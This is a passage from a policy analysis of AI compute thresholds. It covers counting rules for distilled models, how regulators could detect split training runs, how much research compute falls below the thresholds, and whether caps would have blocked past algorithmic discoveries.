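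Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model can leave out nearly all the compute behind it, because the model learns from a larger "teacher" model that was trained separately. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation has since become common among leading developers. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

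Synthetic data, which one model generates for another to train on, raises the same problem. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Casper and colleagues give the example of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but that figure excluded the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned.

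Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never releases it. The company uses another 10²⁵ FLOP to generate training text with the teacher, keeps the text private, and trains a student model on it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The project has used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The table applies five counting rules to the student, each starting from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | What counts toward the student | Total in FLOP | Covered? |
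|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Student's training | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Student's training | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| European Commission | Student's training and the synthetic text | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Student's training, with the threshold lowered to 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic text because the company could use that text to train any model. They would count a teacher model's compute if its output depends on the particular student, as when the teacher responds to what the student produces during training. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted. The Commission follows the recital and also counts the compute for text that the developer generates and discards.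 If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Neither counts the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can work out how much of a student's ability comes from the compute spent on its teacher. Casper and colleagues worry more that developers will move their compute into any activity a law exempts.

The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data could allow this. The Commission exempts such data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The company in the example could therefore take 10²⁵ FLOP off its count by publishing the text, though its rivals could then use it too. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest requiring developers to count anything they themselves released in roughly the six months before a project began.

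Counting everything also has a drawback. If a company uses one teacher to train ten students, the teacher's compute counts ten times, and even a very small student could exceed the threshold. Under a reporting duty, that means extra paperwork, but under a cap the company could keep its powerful teacher and be unable to make small, cheap versions of it.

Pistillo and Villalobos would avoid the need to measure the teacher by lowering the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another. They base this on estimates that reuse can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten, but the savings in their evidence vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. In reinforcement learning, reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, and 2 to 5 when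 it had to do better. A tenfold reduction is therefore probably too strict for students that surpass their teachers, which are the ones that advance the frontier. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest covering any student whose teacher was above the threshold, released or not. That would miss the student in the example, because its teacher was just below the threshold.

They propose a similar correction for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. Expansion saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, so they would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵, or even 2 × 10²⁵. But a cumulative count already includes the compute from both stages of training, so the saving is algorithmic progress like any other. A regulator that corrected for expansion would have no good reason to ignore other methods that save compute.

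### Would a regulator notice?

Cumulative counting relies on developers reporting honestly, and even an honest report can be substantially inaccurate. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect dishonest splitting, mostly with records that cloud companies already keep. They make five assumptions:

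- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- The providers can record the size, speed and data traffic of each job without looking at the customer's code.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist's method starts by screening each job for total operations, speed, and the bandwidth between machines. It flags a job as possible training if any of these exceeds a set level. The level for total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, and they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for a threshold of 10²⁶. The method then adds up a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates. They argue that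 disguising a job would not help, because fake activity can only add to the measurements.

Each run in the five-run example is thirty times the screening level, so the method would detect all five and raise an alarm during the fourth run at the latest.

The 18-month limit allows the regulator to ignore small customers. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 months takes about 5,300 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Seferis and Fist would set the speed level so that anyone below it needs at least three years, which limits them to about 2,600 H100s. They reason that the model would be outdated by then. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, others could match a model trained with the original methods using a twenty-seventh of the compute. However, if a government also slowed algorithmic progress, a violator would lose much less by training slowly.

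Seferis and Fist have not tested the method on real frontier workloads, and they note that public records of cloud jobs do not represent such training. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

The method also examines one customer at a time, so a developer might evade it by using several shell companies. Erben and colleagues suggest that identity checks could cover a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners, as they do in finance. Even then, the EU would need other governments to cooperate, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

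A bigger problem is that many leading developers do not need to rent chips. Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and xAI had a cluster of 100,000 by July 2024. Erben and colleagues warn that checks through cloud companies are less useful when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. Such a developer would not need to split a run to hide it from a cloud provider, because it keeps all the records itself.

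A regulator would then need other evidence, such as registers of large clusters, electricity use, whistleblowers or checks on the chips. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But training methods keep getting more efficient, so the developer of such a model may not have broken any rule.

Better algorithms also make splitting harder to detect. If lawmakers respond by lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, the three-year level falls to about 260 H100s. Far more customers have that many chips, and probably far more than ten providers can supply them.

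Seferis and Fist worry most about decentralized training, which spreads one run over distant sites. Their 2026 paper discusses experiments from 2023 and 2024 that trained models of up to a billion parameters on four separate servers with eight H100s each. The researchers cut communication between the servers about 500-fold. Those 32 chips would need almost 250 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the results do not show that the method works at frontier scale.

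Seferis and Fist add that even after a thousandfold cut, the flow of data would be large and regular enough to stand out, because a training run normally exchanges nothing with the outside world. They admit that their method fails if the sites barely need to communicate, such as when each trains its own expert and the developer combines the experts afterwards. The rule proposed by Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model in that case, so the developer would not have to hide the others.

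Reinforcement learning also weakens detection because much of its compute goes into letting the model attempt tasks, which is inference. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to work out each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on that move. A detector tuned to the heavy data traffic of pretraining could miss almost all of this compute. Seferis and Fist's method could still flag such a job by its size, but it would also flag any large service that answers customers' questions. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pretraining compute.

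### Parts of a model and separate experiments

Seferis and Fist's method adds up a customer's successive jobs without determining whether any parameters passed from one to the next. It would therefore flag a laboratory that ran a hundred unrelated jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP as well as one that trained a single model in a hundred parts. An inspector would find no link between the unrelated jobs and have no violation to report, because a per-run threshold applies only to individual models.

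Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the five successive runs, on 5,000 separate experiments of 3 × 10²² FLOP each. It deletes all 5,000 models and keeps only what it learned, a training method that needs half as much compute. It then uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method. In both Europe and California, the count for that model is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

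The Commission deliberately leaves out the experiments. Its guidelines exempt compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and give exploratory research into more efficient training as an example. Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded experiments, which they see as contributing to the field in general. Casper and colleagues would count discarded versions of the same model, but call basic research a grey area.

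If AI agents run the experiments, interpret the results and rewrite the training code, no human has to learn anything, so the Commission's exemption, read literally, would no longer apply. The agents' experiments would then fall under the general rule, under which providers count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

But somebody would still have to assign those experiments to particular models, and a better training method helps every model the company trains afterwards. Adding the full 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to each model's total would count the same work many times, and any way of dividing it among the models would be arbitrary. The total is well defined only for the company as a whole, which is the level at which a holdings limit or a period budget applies.

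## How much AI research takes place below the thresholds?

Most AI research takes place below the thresholds, whether they are set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers test new methods on small models, and usually only the final run, which trains the model they mean to release, needs that much computation. Estimates for three companies put final runs at between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research compute. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact share below a threshold, because the companies also train models they never release, some of which may be large.

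### From a small trial to the final run

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an idea gets into a model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs, and add the ideas that work to a "core training run".

Suppose a researcher has two ideas, A and B, for saving compute in pretraining. She tests each by training a 100-million-parameter model that uses it and comparing it with an otherwise identical model that does not. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token, or less than an hour on one H100. She then works out how many times as much compute the old method would need to reach the same error. The answer is 1.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so A looks better.

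But the saving may change with scale, so she repeats the trials with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. She increases the text in proportion to the model, so each step up takes a hundred times as much compute. A's factor falls to 1.25 and then 1.04, while B's rises to 1.21 and then 1.33.

To predict what happens in a much larger run, she fits a scaling law to the results, a curve that relates error to compute:

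error = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and she estimates a and b from the trials. If the old method has the values a₀ and b₀, the new one has a₁ and b₁, and E is the same for both, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

(a₀ / a₁)^(1/b₀) × C^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

The factor grows with compute if b₁ is larger than b₀ and shrinks if b₁ is smaller. At 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the curves predict a factor of 1.6 for B and 0.7 for A, so A would waste compute. B's exponent is only about 2 percent larger than the old method's. Random variation between small runs can easily hide a difference of that size, so a company will want a bigger test before it uses B in a final run. Epoch AI notes that developers often call such preparatory runs "derisking runs".

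The table shows the steps, with costs at $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization.

| Step | Parameters | FLOP per model | Cost per model | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $2 | None |
| Second trial | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $170 | None |
| Third trial | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | $17,000 | None |
| Derisking run | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | None |
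| Final run | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $170 million | Both |

A cap at either level would stop only the final run. The three trials of one idea, including the comparison models, take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the compute for the final run could instead test about 5,000 ideas.

Derisking runs can be much larger than the one in the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A derisking run a tenth as large would have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP but less than 10²⁶.

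### What companies spend on final runs

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of training the models the two companies released, and sets the results beside an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

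| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Final runs, share of spending | Final runs, share of FLOP if they use chips twice as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% |

The last column is an illustration, not part of the study. Denain and Wu warn that they measured dollars, not FLOP. A final run keeps its chips busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations. If final runs get twice as many FLOP from each dollar, their share of the operations is nearly twice their share of the spending, though still well under half. Both measures are useful for comparing limits. Thresholds are set in FLOP, but a holdings limit restricts chips, and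 spending is a better guide than FLOP to how long the chips were in use.

A company pays for a model's compute months before it releases the model. Denain and Wu therefore compared spending in each period with the models released in an equally long period starting one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025. The lag is a rule of thumb, so if a company trained a large model during the spending period but took nine months to release it, the method would count that run among the experiments.

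For most models, Denain and Wu started from an estimate of training FLOP and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. These ranges alone mean that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could cost anywhere from about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price, because its inference uses chips less efficiently. The article gives a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for it, while the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values to see how much the totals could vary.

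MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. If Denain and Wu leave out the Hailuo models, the share for final runs drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low because the company's total spending still includes research on Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, final runs took close to half of MiniMax's research compute. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, so the twelve-month total of $141 million may be too low and the 22.6 percent share for final runs too high.

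The OpenAI figure rests on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total. If the period was three years, the total was $6 billion and the share for final runs was about 8 percent.

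The estimates agree well enough to support the main finding that final runs took less than half of each company's research compute, but they are too rough to rank the companies. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

Some final runs also fall below the thresholds. Of the models in the OpenAI estimate, GPT-4.5 was probably the only one above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, and GPT-4o mini below 10²⁵. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges for price and pretraining utilization, MiniMax's research budget for the year would have bought about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Z.ai's about 9 × 10²⁵. On those assumptions, neither company could have reached 10²⁶ even by putting all its research compute into one run.

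### Newer figures

Spending has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose figures come from press reports of the company's projections. Research was therefore about 60 percent of the combined total.

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the $8.945 billion covers only the first half of 2026. Nobody can tell from that total how much went to research, but we can make a rough comparison. Suppose Anthropic trained ten models in those six months with 10²⁶ FLOP each, more than McCandlish says most of its 2026 models took. At $2 per H100-hour, they would have cost about $1.4 billion. That is 16 percent of the total, or about a quarter of the research portion if research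 still took 60 percent. Any larger models would add to this.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It is uncertain whether the compute used in final training runs will grow as quickly. When Epoch AI analysed why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, it found that training runs had been growing more slowly while companies went on building data centres. That leaves more compute for other uses, although Epoch AI expected the runs to start growing again.

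### What the rest of the compute does

The compute outside final runs goes to experiments of many sizes, synthetic data, and models the company never releases. Some of the money also pays for chips that sit idle between jobs.

Some of this spending may have gone to runs above the thresholds. A company may train a very large model and keep it for internal use, use it as a teacher for smaller ones, or abandon it if the results are disappointing. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. A per-run cap would also apply to unreleased models, but Denain and Wu's method counts only models that the public can identify. One unreleased run as expensive as GPT-4.5 would have roughly doubled the share of OpenAI's 2024 spending above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would take several to account for most of the $5 billion.

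Research compute also moves easily from large models to smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. The following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Those assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so total use in these workloads fell by about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The evidence covers one week at one company, and the researchers may have expected the restrictions to be temporary. A permanent cap on large runs would give them even more reason to use the chips for something else.

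### Computation used by research agents

AI agents now write much of the code for experiments, and they start and monitor the jobs. Running the agents is inference, so it never counts as a training run. The experiments they start are separate jobs, and most are small.

In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 days of work, counted in eight-hour days, for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

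In November, OpenAI published a follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median had risen to $2,400 a day in October, and each researcher had 5.7 days of agent work per day. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at the busiest point of an average day. This quadrupling in about two months fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Output had been growing almost as fast before that. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

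These figures measure activity, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI therefore also estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Better models may explain only part of the gain, because researchers also changed which tasks they handed over.

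The agents are much better at some parts of research than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Monitoring is especially useful for research under a per-run cap, because agents that look after the jobs let a researcher keep many small experiments going at once. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, though its researchers also had more compute.

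So far, people have supplied most of the judgment. Interviewees at OpenAI credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The agents' share of compute is probably still small. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days a year. At customer prices, that comes to $600 million a year. If half of that covers the chips, the company spends $300 million on them, which buys 150 million H100-hours at $2 an hour. At an assumed utilization of 10 percent, the agents perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, five times the European threshold, without any training run. Yet $300 million is only 0.6 percent of a compute budget the size of OpenAI's in 2026. The true share may be several times higher, because the heaviest users raise the average far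 above the median.

If use kept doubling every month, it would be 64 times as large after six months. The agents in this example would then take more than a third of the same budget, and the company would have to buy more chips, serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

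## Would compute limits have blocked past algorithmic discoveries?

A per-run cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would have blocked few, if any, of the published discoveries behind recent open models, because researchers made them with much smaller experiments. A tight limit on chips or total FLOP would have delayed many of these discoveries. Some methods, however, give large gains only in large runs. If most future progress comes from such methods, a per-run cap would slow it more than it would have slowed past progress.

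### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute for every model trained in it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
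|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The design behind today's language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| AdamW | A rule for adjusting parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up Transformers by moving less data through memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P | Splits very large models across thousands of chips | Negligible | 480 |
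| Chinchilla scaling laws | Show how to divide compute between model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

A quarter of the innovations needed negligible FLOP. Nearly all of these are more efficient ways to do the same calculation. Since the result is mathematically identical, nobody has to train a whole model to check one, but a short test may still take hundreds of chips.

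Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers could have used no more compute on each than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A hardware limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. US export controls are also unlikely to do so, because rival countries probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

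However, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the increase. If compute use and hardware speed keep growing at these rates until 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

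These trends show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. In Barnett's data, teams with faster hardware also used more FLOP, so experiments may have grown partly because laboratories had the chips to run them.

The totals also cover only the experiments in the published paper, not earlier failures or later work that confirmed a method at larger scale. They omit secret discoveries at closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often had the largest budgets in the field. Barnett also excluded post-training methods, including reinforcement learning. Post-training used much less compute than pretraining at the time, so experiments on it may also have needed less, but its share of compute has since grown.

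### What was possible, and how fast

Barnett's totals add up all the runs in a paper, so they overstate what a per-run cap would have blocked. The total for the Transformer paper is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). A per-run cap between those two figures would not have blocked the work. The gap can be much wider for a paper that trains dozens of small models.

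The distinction makes no difference for thresholds like those in current law. All the experiments on multi-token prediction, the most compute-intensive of the 36 innovations, together used a twenty-sixth of the compute in the EU's threshold. Even the median Barnett projects for 2028 is a tenth of that threshold and a hundredth of California's.

The study is less informative about holdings limits and period budgets. It shows whether an actor could have made each discovery, but a laboratory needs to make many, and its total compute determines how many it can attempt in a year. Under Barnett's example of a period budget, 10²¹ FLOP a month, the Transformer experiments would have used little more than a day's allowance, while the work on multi-token prediction would have taken 32 years.

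The 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. At 40 percent utilization, the company with a million H100s in the earlier examples could do that much computation in about an hour. With 10,000 H100s, it would need a little over four days. If failures and unpublished tests made the true total a thousand times larger, the million chips would need six weeks and the 10,000 chips almost twelve years. Barnett's method would treat the two fleets alike, because either could have run every experiment eventually.

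The result for eight H100s is also weaker than it looks. Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, and nine of those clearly used hardware faster than eight H100s. Eight of the nine help to train models that are too large for one chip. A laboratory with only eight chips would have had little use for most of them, so losing them would hardly have slowed its research. But hardware figures are missing for nine of the eleven innovations that took the most FLOP. Each of those nine would have kept eight H100s busy for more than seven months, so the limit would probably have held back more of the work than the hardware figures suggest.

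### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, whether it saved a little compute or transformed the field. If a few innovations account for most of the progress, the effect of a cap depends mostly on whether it would have blocked those few.

An earlier statistical study estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where those gains came from. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the components together saved only a factor of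 7.9.

They then looked for methods whose savings change with the size of the run. They compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They fitted a scaling law of the kind described earlier to each. The exponent b was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with its compute C as

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

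The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

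The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that developers should increase model size and data equally. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction saves less than 10 percent of the compute in runs between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. It cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2 at GPT-2's scale, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

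These two changes and some smaller improvements multiply to a total factor of 3,360, with the two changes making up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Small developers gained far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20.

The largest of these numbers depend on a long extrapolation. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP while the conclusions extended to 10²³. The revised paper stops at 1.3 × 10²², still about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes accounted for most of the progress across that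 range. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better tuning might have helped the LSTM, which few researchers have tried to scale up.

Mixture of experts may be another case. Gundlach and colleagues assume it reduces training compute by a factor of two at any scale, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the saving grows with compute and predicts it can exceed a factor of seven at 10²² FLOP. Some algorithms also have benefits unrelated to training efficiency. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious. It later became important in much larger models such as Google's PaLM.

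Sanderson and colleagues call methods like these compute-dependent, and methods that help about equally at every scale compute-independent. They tested the distinction on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, multi-query attention needed about 1.5 times as much compute as the standard method, and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, needed about twice as much. In the larger model, both came close to matching the standard method. The improvement with scale fits the theory, but neither method saved compute at either size. Three supposedly compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger. The two sizes are too close together to show how either kind of method behaves at the frontier, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped each run after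 about a twelfth of the usual training.

Some algorithmic improvements help less in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares AdamW with newer rules for adjusting a model's parameters. Some of the new rules trained models with under a billion parameters 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Poor tuning may explain the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that such rules keep their advantage if researchers correctly adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model grows.

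Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data, which is another source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Cleaning data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. Even so, researchers can often test a change to the data by training small models, and a per-run cap would do little to stop them. Patel and Han also note that many changes to model design were useful mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that their small experiments could not measure.

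### When a cap on run size would work better

If progress depends mostly on methods that need scale, a per-run cap limits what developers gain from them and hides their value, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example. Suppose a new method had the same advantage in scaling slope over today's Transformers as the Transformer had over the LSTM. Increasing runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP would then multiply its compute savings by about six. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would prevent both that sixfold gain and the hundredfold increase in compute.

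Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that this makes caps on run size more promising and bans on algorithmic research less necessary. Supporters of such bans worry that any fixed cap will soon be too loose, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. But if much of that fall came from applying a few methods in ever larger runs, it would slow once the runs stopped growing.

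Tillman illustrates this with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months if runs kept growing, but only every 13 months if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the improvement at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the Transformer.

But those figures are for a cap 100 million times lower than 10²⁶ FLOP. The known examples of scale-dependent methods were already useful far below today's thresholds. The Chinchilla correction more than halves the compute needed at GPT-2's scale, and the Transformer outperformed the LSTM in some of the smallest runs anyone has compared. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would hide only methods that look unimpressive at every scale up to the cap and become valuable above it. Such methods may exist, but none of these studies included runs large enough to find one.

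Researchers can also detect a difference in slope without large runs. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's steeper slope with models of under 30 million parameters, using eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips for three days. But they already knew which design had won, and a laboratory with thousands of untested ideas would find it harder to choose among them. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

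A per-run cap reduces this problem for a company with many chips, because the company only needs methods that work at the permitted size and can test them at that size. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the million H100s in the earlier example could run about 125 full-size tests a year, while 10,000 H100s could run only about one. A holdings limit therefore interferes more with the large-scale tests that scale-dependent methods require. A low enough holdings limit also keeps training runs small, so strong scale dependence is a reason to limit run size, whether through a per-run cap or a holdings limit. Strong scale dependence favours a per-run cap in particular when the alternative is a holdings limit loose enough to allow very large runs.

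Recent progress gives little sign that developers need ever larger training runs. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data more likely explains the gains. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP also suggests plenty is left to discover below that level. Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from its successes. Tillman thinks this is likely but finds no conclusive evidence. In any case, developers already use reinforcement learning successfully on models that a cap at 10²⁶ would permit.

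A cap could also delay a discovery without reducing its eventual benefit. Tillman points out that a scale-dependent method found late, when much more compute is available, may cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, rather than the factor of three it would have saved earlier. If regulators later raised the cap, developers could gain both from larger runs and from methods that suddenly became worth using.

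### Working with less compute

Past experiments show how researchers worked when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. If compute becomes scarce, Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and choose different problems, favouring methods that take little compute to develop and that help models trained with little compute. Sanderson and colleagues also expect researchers to shift towards compute-independent methods and to make compute-dependent ones work with less.

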